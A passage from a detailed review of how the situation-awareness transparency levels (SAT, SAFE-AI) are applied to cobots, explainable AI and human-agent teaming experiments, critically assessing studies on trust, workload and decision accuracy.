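No controlled experiment in a factory appears to have compared the SAT levels. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) uses the model in a test with robots, though not for factory work. It describes an interface for several people who control several robots together, and links the interface's features to the three levels. But the display modes differ in where the information appears (over the robots, at the edges of the screen or in both places), so comparing them would not show which level helped.

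Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026), in *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, ran a larger laboratory experiment with 80 engineering students and a cobot, varying how the robot gave its cues. In one task, person and robot took turns adding blocks to a tower, and people finished fastest with no cues. In the other, the two guided a ball along a path together, each controlling a different direction. Performance in this task improved as the cues became richer, and people finished fastest when a projector displayed instructions, the robot's intentions and its status on the work surface.

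A plausible explanation is that turn-taking already makes the robot's next action obvious, so a cue is only one more thing to attend to. But Biton and colleagues do not report average times or test statistics for these comparisons, so the size of the effects is unknown. The projection also seems to have contained more information than the spoken cues, which were phrases such as "Pull right", so its advantage could come from its content, its location, or both.

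Biton and colleagues also made the robot fail on purpose. Unexpected movements reduced people's sense of safety the most, while breakdowns mainly made the robot seem less reliable. They recommend showing workers the robot's planned path, although they did not test a path display separately.

### When withholding information helps

For a team, the drawbacks of sharing information can outweigh the benefits. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) examines robots that communicate through their movements, for example by exaggerating a reach to show which block they are going for. Exaggerated movements take longer, and a person may need to see several examples to learn from them. The researchers call a robot "opaque" if a person would end up with the same belief about it whatever its hidden abilities were.

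In the simplest example, a person and a robot start at position 0.6 on a line from 0 to 2 and jointly move along it for five turns. On each turn, the person can move 0.2 and the robot moves 0.1. They earn 1 point for finishing at the near block (position 0) and 2 points for the far block (position 2). The robot is either "capable" and can move both ways, or "confused" and can move only towards the near block. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable.

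The person and a capable robot could reach the far block, since 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.1. If the robot were confused, the person would pull against it and they would reach only 0.6 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.1, which earns nothing. Committing to the far block therefore earns an expected 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, compared with a certain 1 point for the near block. A capable robot could reveal its ability by moving towards the far block, but the simulated person's belief changes gradually and there are only five turns. Both kinds of robot do best by heading for the near block, so the person never learns which kind it is.

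In further simulations, opaque behaviour, which avoids the drawbacks of revealing the robot's ability, was the best choice more often when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly.

Sagheb and colleagues then tested the idea with people. In an online experiment, 30 participants shared control of a simulated car for three moves at a time and scored higher overall with the opaque partner. In a laboratory experiment, 13 people took turns with a robot arm to build towers of six blocks. They correctly identified whether the robot was capable 75% of the time when it was transparent and 48% when it was opaque, about the same as guessing, but they still scored significantly higher with the opaque robot. Neither experiment found a clear preference for one kind of robot.

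The scoring in the tower task helps to explain this result. The team gained 0.5 points when the person and robot chose the same block and lost 0.5 when they chose different ones, while a taller block added only 0.1. The person chose first, so predicting the robot's choice helped the team score. The opaque robot picked the same block whether or not it was capable, which Sagheb and colleagues suggest made it easier to predict. In SAT terms, it concealed a constraint on its choices (Level 2) but made its next action (Level 1) easier to anticipate.

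The result is therefore a poor reason to hide a cobot's next movement. It also depends on the robot having to communicate through its actions. A label that read "This robot can lift only small blocks" would give the worker the same information without using up a turn, though reading it would still take some attention. A worker who spends months beside the same cobot also has far more time to learn from its behaviour than the participants did, and transparency did better in the simulations when there was more time to learn.

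## How did the levels enter explainable AI?

Researchers in automated driving and industrial robotics used the levels to design displays for moving machines. Explainable AI more often deals with a program's output, such as a diagnosis or a label on a photograph. The levels entered this field mainly through a framework by Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They knew the SAT model but built their own levels directly on Endsley's theory of situation awareness.

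### What explainable AI set out to do

In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched its Explainable Artificial Intelligence research programme. It sought machine-learning models that people could understand better but that still made accurate predictions. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) quotes DARPA's other aims, which were to explain individual decisions to users, help them understand a system's strengths and weaknesses, and give them an idea of how it would behave.

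These aims already include reasons and predictions. Participants in the programme wrote in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that it tried to produce explanations for users as well as developers, and that it ran user studies to check whether the explanations helped.

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, were more critical of the wider field. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on research needs for military teams, found that much of the work was centred in computer science. It described an old weakness in AI explanations, using the example of MYCIN, an early medical program that explained its conclusions by listing the chain of rules it had followed. This gave people some insight but reflected a narrow idea of what makes a good explanation. The report borrowed the word "soliloquies" for explanations that recite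 a system's entire reasoning, including parts the user doesn't need or can't follow.

In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) made the related criticism that researchers had developed many ways to extract information from AI systems but had done little to match it to particular people's needs. Many researchers also justified explanations as a way to increase trust, whereas Sanneman and Shah, like Chen and colleagues, aimed for calibrated trust.

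Later figures support the complaint about users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study. A keyword search can miss studies, but even if this one found only a tenth of them, the share would be 7%.

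### Three levels of explanation

Sanneman and Shah first published their three levels of explanation in *A Situation Awareness-Based Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2020), which appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on explainable agents. The 2022 version, which they named SAFE-AI, also defines three levels and adds advice on workload and trust.

**Level 1, for perception,** covers what the system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs. If a program rejects a loan application, the Level 1 information is the applicant's data and the rejection.

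**Level 2, for comprehension,** covers why the system made the decision and how the decision relates to the system's goals. The applicant might learn that existing debts counted most against the application. For a robot, this level includes goals, constraints, costs and rewards.

**Level 3, for projection,** covers what the system will do next, what it would do in a similar case, and what would have to change for a different outcome. The applicant might learn that the program would have approved the loan if their debts had been £2,000 lower.

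The difference between Levels 2 and 3 matters because a reason for one decision may not be enough to predict another. An applicant who knows that debt was the problem still doesn't know how much to repay. Sanneman and Shah describe two kinds of prediction that a Level 3 explanation can support. In backward reasoning, a person starts with the outcome they want and works out which inputs would produce it. In forward simulation, they start with a change, such as a new constraint on a robot's route, and work out what the system would do.

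SAFE-AI also has a rule for plans, which the car and cobot frameworks put at different levels. A plan is Level 1 if it is the output of a planning program, and Level 3 if an agent is already carrying it out, because it then shows what the agent will do next. The rule is clear, but the same information can change levels under it. The convoy's detour would be Level 1 while the operator was considering it and Level 3 once the vehicles set off, although the only change on the map would be a dashed line turning solid.

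### Working out what a person needs to know

Sanneman and Shah recommend using Endsley's goal-directed task analysis to decide what belongs in an explanation. The designer first lists a person's main goals and divides them into smaller ones, then identifies the decisions that each smaller goal requires. For each decision, the designer writes down what the person must perceive, comprehend and project. As the last step, the designer looks for techniques that can supply the information that concerns the AI.

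They illustrate the result with an imaginary rover that searches for water on another planet. The rover follows an exploration policy it learned through training, and a separate machine-learning program classifies rocks from photographs. An engineer monitors the rover's condition, a scientist monitors its research, and either can ask it to do something different. The 2020 version lists what each person needs.

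| Level | Engineer | Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Terrain, battery level, planned path, next stop and next research task | Photograph of the rock, its classification and the next research task |
| Level 2 | Cost of each path, battery use for the path and for each task, rewards for possible tasks | Rewards for possible tasks, features behind the classification (such as colour), its sensitivity to light |
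| Level 3 | Farthest distance the rover can travel on its battery, charge left after each possible task | Predicted classification under different lighting |

The engineer doesn't see the features behind the rock's classification, and the scientist doesn't see the battery data. A skilled engineer might be able to calculate the Level 3 information from the Level 2 information, but Sanneman and Shah recommend displaying it when the calculation is too complex or time is short.

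In this example, Sanneman and Shah give the result of an analysis but not its steps. The scientist presumably needs to know about sensitivity to light to decide whether to photograph a rock again, but Sanneman and Shah do not mention that decision. They also did not build the rover's display or test it on anyone, so the example illustrates their method but does not show that it produces better explanations.

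### Testing awareness, workload and trust

To measure awareness, Sanneman and Shah propose an adapted SAGAT, the test that pauses a simulation to ask questions. They base the questions on the needs identified in the task analysis. The rover's engineer might be asked for the current battery level (Level 1), the power required to reach the next location (Level 2), and whether the battery can cover both the journey and the research task (Level 3).

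These questions have clear answers, but they test the engineer's knowledge of the battery more than of the AI. If the battery is at 50%, the journey needs 20% and the task needs 15%, an engineer who knows these numbers can answer all three questions without knowing why the rover chose that destination. A test of comprehension should also ask why the rover chose it, although the experimenter would then have to establish the right answer, which may be difficult for a learned policy.

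To assess workload, they recommend the NASA-TLX questionnaire and measures of how well people perform. They distinguish the "local" load of reading one explanation from the "global" load of all the explanations a person receives over time. Ten short explanations may each be easy to read but together take too much attention from the rest of the job.

They recommend measuring trust with both a questionnaire and a measure of behaviour, such as how much people rely on the system, and comparing both with what the system can actually do. They distinguish "local" trust in a particular function or setting from "global" trust in the system as a whole. For example, a car trained mainly on motorways may deserve more trust there than on city streets.

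Explanations can help people make these judgements by covering Lee and See's three factors. In one example, a factory robot tells a co-worker that it can lift parts of up to 10 kg but can't sense whether someone is in its workspace (purpose). It says it moves objects according to pre-programmed schedules (process) and places them correctly 90% of the time (performance). Sanneman and Shah add that the quality of a system's explanations is separate from its performance, since a program can classify images well but explain its classifications badly.

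### Did Sanneman and Shah adopt the SAT model?

SAFE-AI is better described as similar to the SAT model than as an adoption of it. Sanneman and Shah say that their levels "map closely" to Endsley's and that their approach is similar to that of Chen and colleagues. They cite the Army report and compare SAFE-AI with the SAT model throughout the 2022 paper.

They call the SAT model "agent-centric" because it starts with information about the agent, and their own framework, SAFE-AI, "human-centric" because it starts with what a particular person needs to know. This slightly overstates the contrast, since Chen and colleagues also wanted to support the operator's awareness. The more practical difference is that SAFE-AI includes a procedure for choosing what information each user gets. The two frameworks' levels also differ in content.

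| Content | SAT model | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's goals | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| A proposed plan | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| A plan in progress | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| Reasons and constraints | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Predicted outcomes | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| What would change the outcome | No category | Level 3 |

Sanneman and Shah moved goals to Level 2 because a goal can explain an action. They added counterfactuals (what would happen under different conditions) to Level 3. Atakishiyev and colleagues based their Level 3 for cars on that addition.

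Sanneman and Shah consider the two frameworks "complementary". A designer could start with a display based on the SAT model, remove what a particular user doesn't need and add what the model leaves out. For the rover, they say the model leaves out the features behind a classification, its sensitivity, the effects of changed inputs, and the inputs and outputs of the machine-learning program.

The point about inputs is doubtful. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that the Level 1 display in the Autonomous Squad Member experiment already showed what the robot perceived of its surroundings and nearby soldiers. Counterfactuals are a clearer addition.

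Because the frameworks differ, the military experiments support SAFE-AI only indirectly. Sanneman and Shah cite them as evidence that more transparent displays improve comprehension and prediction. But the experiments tested displays for military agents, so they provide little evidence about whether counterfactuals help someone judge a loan decision or a medical image. Sanneman and Shah call for tests in different settings because researchers have mostly studied situation awareness in environments that change as people work.

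The frameworks could also lead designers to make different choices when time is short. The levels in the SAT model are separate, so a display may be able to leave out the reasons. Under SAFE-AI, which follows Endsley, a person pursuing a goal needs all three levels of awareness but may get some of it from elsewhere.

Chien, Yang and Yu adopted the SAT model directly in XFlag, a system that detects fake news articles. XFlag classifies each article with a neural network that processes text in sequence. It then produces reasons for the classification using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the result. XFlag uses the SAT model only to organise what users see into the system's goals, the justification for its decision and its uncertainty.

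Jessie Chen, the lead author of the Army report, was also a link between the two fields. She edited the journal issue that published both SAFE-AI and XFlag, and she joined Endsley and explainable AI researchers on the National Academies panel *Explainable AI, System Transparency, and Human Machine Teaming*.

### Transparency now, explanation later

Sanneman and Shah count any information that helps a person understand an AI system's behaviour as an explanation, even a current battery reading. Endsley (2019) used a narrower definition in a conference presentation, *Explainable and Transparent AI*. She described explainability as often being about the past, focused on why something happened and separate from the system's outputs. She described transparency as working in real time, covering a wider range of needs and forming part of the operator's interface.

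The National Academies committee similarly distinguished "display transparency", which supports situation awareness, from "explainability", which mainly improves a person's mental model (their lasting idea of how the system works).

The rover's scientist could use both. During the mission, a display might show that the classifier has low confidence about the rock ahead. A review at the end of the week might show that the classifier often makes mistakes in shadow. That explanation comes too late for this week's decisions, but it could make the scientist more careful with shaded rocks next week.

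The committee believes that people making decisions under time pressure will depend mainly on the real-time display, while explanations will help them understand the system better next time. When there is enough time, both the display and the explanations can affect the decision directly. A planning aid could explain its recommendation before a commander chooses, but a collision warning has to be understandable at once.

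The committee noted that others argue people in demanding military environments will be too busy to evaluate an AI system while it is working. They would have to learn about it beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in reviews. The committee called for research into which information people need at each stage.

The SAT levels do not separate transparency from explanation. "Fog on the original road" is a Level 2 reason whether it appears beside a proposed detour or in a report the next day. The experiments with RoboLeader and with drivers in fog suggest that a short reason can help during the decision. Designers therefore shouldn't save every reason for afterwards, though a long account of the system's reasoning usually has to wait.

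Reviews also have to keep up with changes in the system. Endsley (2023) points out in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that AI can change as it learns, and users may not notice. If an update fixes the classifier's problem with shadows, what the scientist learned last week could lead them to reject correct classifications. The display would need to alert the scientist to the change, because an explanation of the old version would be misleading.

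### Turning the theory into engineering requirements

A display can show only the information its system has. The National Academies committee suggested that, to work well with people, AI systems may need models of their surroundings, their human teammates and their own limitations. In *Governing the Transition to Action*, Hildebrandt (2026) developed this idea into ten requirements for "artificial situation awareness" in AI decision support. The term refers to engineering functions and doesn't imply that the software is conscious.

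Hildebrandt took the first three requirements from Endsley's levels. The others draw on the SAT model, on research into how awareness is distributed across teams, on theories of automation, and on the need to store and trace information in software.

| Requirement | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Real-time perception | Process live data and maintain a current record of conditions |
| 2. Structured comprehension | Combine the data into a coherent picture using knowledge of the field |
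| 3. Projection | Model future conditions, emerging risks and the time available |
| 4. Temporal depth | Keep a history covering seconds to weeks |
| 5. Transparency | Let operators inspect its internal state in a form that suits the work |
| 6. Operator state modelling | Estimate each operator's workload, attention, awareness and trust |
| 7. Auditability | Record the path from data through reasoning to output |
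| 8. Governed activation | Use explicit rules to decide when to inform, recommend or act |
| 9. Inter-agent coherence | Detect and resolve disagreements between its software agents |
| 10. Self-monitoring | Assess its own reliability and recognise the limits of its competence |

Hildebrandt's summary of the SAT model puts planned actions in Level 3, although the 2018 paper he cites puts plans in Level 1. This difference has little effect on his requirements, because Requirement 5 covers the system's internal state without dividing it into levels.

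He applies the requirements to a proposed system for simulated air traffic control. An aircraft turns left to avoid bad weather, which puts it on course to pass too close to another aircraft. One agent detects the turn and another looks up the required separation of five nautical miles. The system also finds that controllers resolved similar cases by telling an aircraft to descend. A supervising agent checks that the other agents' assessments agree.

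With four to five minutes left, the rules for Requirement 8 call for an urgent recommendation, and the controller sees the predicted conflict, possible solutions and the earlier cases. In less serious situations, the system would only inform the controller or make an ordinary recommendation. In a critical situation, it would prepare a response that the controller could accept with a single action. It could never issue the command itself, because the controller is legally responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

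Hildebrandt rated three ways of building decision aids with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, against the ten requirements. A model used only as a chatbot gave minimal support for comprehension and projection and met none of the other requirements. A model that retrieves documents partly met four. A group of agents connected to a structured database could "in principle" meet all ten.

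These ratings come from analysis, not tests. The third design does well partly because it includes a component for each requirement. Hildebrandt acknowledges that self-monitoring is the hardest requirement to meet, and that it is unclear how far current technology can achieve it or model the operator's state. He also warns that agents built on the same language model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

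Hildebrandt is also generous in what he counts as transparency. He includes the system's workflow record, which shows which agents ran, in what order, and what information each received and produced. This record would be valuable in an investigation, but a controller with four minutes to separate two aircraft has little time to study it. In Endsley's terms, it is closer to material for a later explanation. It also shows a language model's inputs and outputs, but not how the model reached its answer.

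### What the levels leave to the designer

The levels can help a designer find gaps in an explanation. Sanneman and Shah found that much of explainable AI concentrates on Level 2, and they knew of no system that covered all three levels. A designer who has explained why a program rejected an application can use Level 3 as a reminder to explain what would change the decision. Task analysis gives the designer a reason to leave out information that doesn't support a decision someone makes.

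The framework gives less help with how much detail to include. Some research that Sanneman and Shah cite favours short explanations, while other work found that completeness mattered more than brevity for users' accuracy and trust. They also set aside the choice of format, such as text, pictures or speech. Designers have to settle these questions by testing explanations with the people who will use them. Experiments on AI advice suggest that a convincing explanation can also make people accept the AI's mistakes.

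The levels also do not determine which method should generate the content. A designer could explain how a rock was classified using LIME, which fits a simpler model to estimate which features mattered most in one image. A saliency map would highlight important parts of the photograph, and a concept-based method would estimate how much an idea chosen by the scientist, such as "layered", influenced the classification. SAFE-AI places all three methods at Level 2, but it has no rule for choosing between them and no test of whether their explanations describe what actually produced the classification.

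## Do layered explanations improve decisions made with AI?

Explanations built from the levels often help people understand what a system is doing. The evidence that they improve decisions is weaker, partly because many experiments measure only trust or understanding. The agents in the main experiments also followed rules or scripts written by researchers, whereas explainable AI mostly concerns systems that learn from data.

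### Six displays in a missile game

In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022) tested the levels separately instead of adding them in order. They recruited 180 people online for a game in which players shoot down missiles before they hit cities. Some missiles are harmless, and drifting clouds hide part of the screen. An aiming agent can move the crosshair, but the player can take over at any time. The researchers set the agent to make the wrong choice 20% of the time, either aiming at a harmless missile or ignoring a dangerous one.

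Daronnat and colleagues tested six displays, each with a group of 30 players. Each level had a "descriptive" display, meant to inform the player's own decision, and a "prescriptive" one, meant to guide the player towards a particular choice. Everyone first played without help. They then played with the agent alone, with the display alone and with both, in varying order.

The table covers the sessions with a display but no aiming agent. Changes are in percentage points, compared with playing without help. Accuracy is the share of a player's hits that were on dangerous missiles.

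| Display | Level and type | Change in dangerous missiles hit | Change in accuracy | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red shapes for threats, green for harmless missiles | Level 1, prescriptive | −1 | −1 | 3.25 |
| Priority numbers | Level 1, descriptive | +4 | +5 | 3.72 |
| Red squares, larger for more urgent threats | Level 2, prescriptive | +7 | +1 | 4.27 |
| Missile paths | Level 2, descriptive | +3 | +5 | 4.75 |
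| The agent's planned order of targets | Level 3, prescriptive | −9 | −1 | 4.05 |
| Graph of the team's performance | Level 3, descriptive | 0 | +2 | 4.30 |

The choice of display accounted for about 14% of the variation in how much the number of missiles hit changed, and 11% for accuracy. The figures do not support Daronnat and colleagues' conclusion that Level 1 explanations led to better performance. The two Level 1 displays had quite different results, and the Level 2 displays did better on average on both measures. The researchers also compared the six groups with one another but did not test level and type as separate factors.

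The displays do not fit the levels well either. The numbers and the red squares both rank the missiles by priority, yet one is at Level 1 and the other at Level 2. The agent's planned order of targets is Level 1 information under the 2014 definitions, and the performance graph shows the team's performance so far but does not predict what will happen. The poor results at "Level 3" are therefore weak evidence about forecasts.

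The case for descriptive displays is somewhat better, since they raised accuracy by an average of 4 points while the prescriptive ones left it almost unchanged. But the priority numbers, which did well on both measures, seem more prescriptive than descriptive because they indicated which missiles to target.

The players in these sessions had no agent to supervise, so the results show which displays help people shoot but not which help them judge an agent's choices. When the agent was aiming too, players who saw its plan left it in control for longer than players who saw the coloured shapes, the red squares or the missile paths. It is unclear whether this was an improvement, because Daronnat and colleagues measured how long players controlled the crosshair but did not separate the corrections needed when the agent was wrong from unnecessary ones.

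Their conclusion that Level 2 explanations increase trust is also doubtful. With the agent present, the only significant difference in trust they report was between a Level 1 display (the coloured shapes) and a Level 3 display (the agent's plan). Trust was higher in the plan group, but they state the opposite in their discussion. The test statistic also implies 60 ratings per group, so they treated each player's two ratings as if they came from different people. Workload and self-rated situation awareness did not differ significantly between the displays.

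### Ship navigators and a collision-avoidance system

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 professional ship navigators to interpret displays from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

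*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) lays the groundwork for the displays. The simplest display is a radar screen with the ship's planned track in three six-minute steps and a label showing whether it intends to give way. The next layer adds reasoning by marking the ship on a collision course in red, highlighting another relevant ship in orange, and showing where there is room to manoeuvre. The fullest display also identifies every other vessel and gives the status of the sensors.

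This order reverses the system's processing, going from decision to analysis to input. Van de Merwe and colleagues reasoned that supervisors first want to know whether the system can avoid a collision, and only then how it reached its decision. The first two layers roughly match SAT Levels 1 and 2. The third contains more of the system's input, whereas SAT Level 3 contains a forecast and its uncertainty.

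In the experiment, more transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic, in which obstacles restricted the ship's manoeuvres, generally made the system harder to understand, but transparency offset this effect by helping navigators understand the system's reasoning.

The drawback was that navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues advised care in using such displays for urgent tasks. At sea, a supervisor who sees a conflict developing over several six-minute steps probably has time for some extra reading.

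The navigators' task was to interpret what the system was doing, so the experiment is better evidence about understanding than about decisions. A supervisor also has to notice when a clearly explained plan is bad and step in. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found that their added layers did not improve awareness at every level, and they observed a worrying tendency towards passive decision-making. Participants preferred the layers that supported projection, but preferring a display does not necessarily make someone more likely to intervene.

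### Is "what" enough without "why"?

*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) separated a robot's actions from its reasons more clearly. Each of the 72 participants worked with a simulated robot, RescueBot, to find eight victims and carry them to safety in the right order. The robot followed the same rules for everyone, but its messages differed between four groups of 18.

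The silent robot sent messages only when it needed help. The second robot also reported its actions and findings, such as moving to an area or finding a victim. The third added reasons, such as "because it is the closest unsearched area". The adaptive robot generally gave each reason only once, and in the last five minutes it sent only the most important messages.

Each participant did two tasks. In one, the human and robot had four victims each and could work almost independently. In the other, they shared all eight victims, and the robot needed help because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls. Verhagen and colleagues paused each task twice to ask SAGAT questions about the robot, following the method Sanneman and Shah had proposed.

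| Measure | Silent | What | What and why | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (average rank) | 33.3 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 88.3 |
| Self-rated understanding (average rank) | 32.7 | 73.8 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
| Reliance (average rank) | 56.3 | 69.7 | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Correct SAGAT answers, separate work | 18% | 42% | 47% | 44% |
| Correct SAGAT answers, shared work | 56% | 59% | 71% | 69% |

Hearing what the robot was doing accounted for nearly all the gain in trust. It also more than doubled the share of correct answers when the person and robot worked separately. Adding reasons did not significantly increase trust, understanding or awareness any further. Neither workload nor team performance in the rescue differed significantly between the groups.

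Reasons may have mattered more for reliance, which Verhagen and colleagues measured as the share of victims that the person found first but left for the robot to rescue. People relied on the robot significantly more when it gave reasons than when it was silent, but hearing only what it was doing made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that one message caused the increase. The robot that reported only its actions said it was moving to an area, while the robot that also gave reasons added "to pick up" a particular victim. Under the 2014 definitions, this addition is a goal, which belongs to Level 1. The increase in reliance may therefore have come from a fuller account of what the robot was doing.

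The awareness result in the shared task has a similar problem. Only the group that always heard reasons scored significantly higher than the silent group. But two of the eight questions were about which victims the robot could not carry or identify, and the answers were in the reasons it gave ("because I am forbidden to carry critically injured adults"). No question was about why the robot acted as it did, so the test could have missed a deeper understanding of its choices.

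With 18 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. It is good evidence that a robot should report its actions, but it cannot show that giving reasons for them is useless. The adaptive robot's results suggest giving most reasons only once as a compromise, since people did about as well that way.

### How consistent are the effects?

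The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers 17 experiments on safety-critical work published by January 2021. Just over half were military, and the rest came from fields such as driving, aviation and nuclear power. Eight used the SAT model.

In the nine experiments that measured situation awareness, more transparency either improved it or made no difference. Only two experiments found an increase in workload. One measured workload by how long people's eyes rested on the display, and the other found the increase mainly in ratings of physical demand, perhaps because there was more text to read. The remaining workload results showed no change or a reduction.

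The effect of transparency on performance depended on the person's role. When people judged an agent's proposals, transparency usually helped them accept good advice and reject bad advice, though response times rose in some experiments and fell in others. People who supervised automation and could intervene also tended to do better with transparency. People who only monitored an agent showed little sign of benefiting, but hardly any of those experiments measured performance.

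In one aviation experiment, participants acting as air traffic controllers had fewer conflicts between aircraft when the display was more transparent. In another, airline pilots reviewing suggested diversions to alternative landing sites checked less when they had more information about the plan. Checking less saves effort if the plan is sound, but pilots could miss a mistake.

The review cautions against applying these findings too broadly. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task, often students, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Every experiment added information cumulatively, so the review cannot show which level produced a benefit. Results can also depend on the test used. In one experiment, transparency improved awareness on SAGAT but not on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which asks people to rate their own awareness. Daronnat and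 colleagues used a short version of SART, so they may have missed real differences.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators that show why results from simple automation may not apply to more independent agents. In the first two experiments, the automation controlled individual plant components, and displaying its activity helped operators respond faster and detect more problems, with lower workload. In the second experiment, operators also rated their awareness higher when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

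In the third experiment, an agent carried out procedures across the whole plant, and separate screens showed its current and past actions. Operators with these screens showed none of the earlier benefits, and they detected fewer process deviations and checked less of the plant's information. The review suggests that they struggled to watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the new screens drew their attention away. Both the screen design and the type of agent differed from the earlier experiments, so either could explain the result.

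### When the advice is wrong

A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens found that transparency made people working with automation faster and more accurate. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) summarise it in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, but describe the benefit to accuracy as large in one place and small to medium in another. The meta-analysis also found that transparency made people depend more on automation. Greater dependence helps only when the automation's advice is better than the person's judgement.

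Pharmer and colleagues tested this with Caskade, a program that advised psychology students on how to steer a simulated ship away from another. In the first experiment, with 72 students, Caskade gave the wrong direction in four of the 32 situations that required a turn. The students learned beforehand that its advice was based on safety, efficiency and the collision rules, which generally favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship.

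An earlier version of the program had ignored the collision rules. Pharmer and colleagues report that students now accepted correct advice to turn left, against the usual rule, 61% of the time, up from 48% in the earlier experiment. They accepted wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%. Calibrated trust should produce this pattern, and the researchers attribute the change to the explanation.

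However, the comparison is weak because the program had changed along with the explanation, and the students were different people. Pharmer and colleagues also give the earlier acceptance rate for left turns as 63% in their introduction, which would mean no improvement. In the new experiment, the students barely distinguished good advice from bad, accepting 72% of the correct turns and 68% of the wrong ones.

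The second experiment was a fairer test because it compared two groups directly. Half of the 56 students saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation, and half did not. The program was now wrong in eight of the 32 turns, mostly on the hardest problems.

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Advice that was right | Advice that students accepted (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
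| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

Showing confidence made no significant difference to acceptance, safety or trust. Students who saw it accepted more of the wrong advice than the other group did (61% compared with 51%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The numbers may be part of the reason, since they ranged only from 65% to 80% while the program's actual accuracy ranged from 59% to 100%. A student who saw 78% could not have known that such advice was always right. Students also received a score after every problem, and both groups could have learned from it that hard problems were risky.

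A percentage alone also doesn't show people what to check. In Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, the planner was wrong in three of every eight missions, and people caught the most mistakes with a display that listed specific unknowns instead. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but specific doubts may be more useful than an overall score.

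Trust ratings would have been a poor substitute for counting these decisions. In Caskade's first experiment, differences in trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation in how often students followed advice. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation across studies between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it.

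### What a scripted agent can and cannot show

None of the agents in the four main experiments was a trained model, as far as the researchers describe them.

| Experiment | Source of the agent's behaviour | Source of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Daronnat and colleagues | Aiming program set to be right 80% of the time | Six graphics designed for the game |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | Traffic situations that a navigator built in a simulator | Layers that the researchers designed from a task analysis |
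| Verhagen and colleagues | Written rules for searching and rescuing | Set messages that matched the rules |
| Pharmer and colleagues | Scoring formula, with errors added on purpose | Description of the formula, or confidence values assigned by difficulty |

Scripts work well in experiments because researchers can give everyone the same advice and mistakes, and they know the right answer in advance. RescueBot followed the same rules in all four groups, so Verhagen and colleagues could attribute differences in trust to its messages. Researchers can also include enough wrong advice to measure whether people reject it, which might take a very long time with a system that rarely fails.

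A scripted agent's explanations are usually true by design. RescueBot's programmers wrote both the rule for choosing the closest area left to search and the message explaining that choice, so the explanation is correct. A trained model may have no such rule, so a separate method may have to estimate the reason for its advice afterwards. That estimate can be wrong even when the advice is right.

Students were told that Caskade weighed safety, efficiency and the collision rules. To create a mistake in the first experiment, the experimenters had it recommend the opposite of the best manoeuvre on those three factors. The explanation was therefore accurate for the good advice but misleading for the bad advice, when students most needed an accurate one.

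Scripted mistakes may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. An experimenter can spread errors evenly or tie them to difficulty, as Pharmer and colleagues did. A learned system's errors may instead cluster in conditions that were rare in its training data. Suppose a ship's system mistakes a small fishing boat for a buoy in heavy rain. Its display could show a plan that would be sensible if the object were a buoy, and the rain might also keep the supervisor from noticing the mistake.

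Results from scripted agents are therefore best read as estimates of how much an accurate explanation can help. To extend them to learned systems, researchers would have to record whether each explanation was correct, as well as whether the advice was. The most important cases would be bad advice given with a convincing but incorrect reason, because experiments with only accurate explanations cannot show how often incorrect ones would mislead people.

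## Do the levels fit systems that learned their behaviour?

Unlike a scripted agent, a learned system may contain nothing that a programmer would recognise as a goal or a reason. This leads to an objection to using the SAT model for such systems:

1. Each level names something that an agent holds. Level 1 includes its goal and plan, Level 2 its reasons, and Level 3 its forecast.
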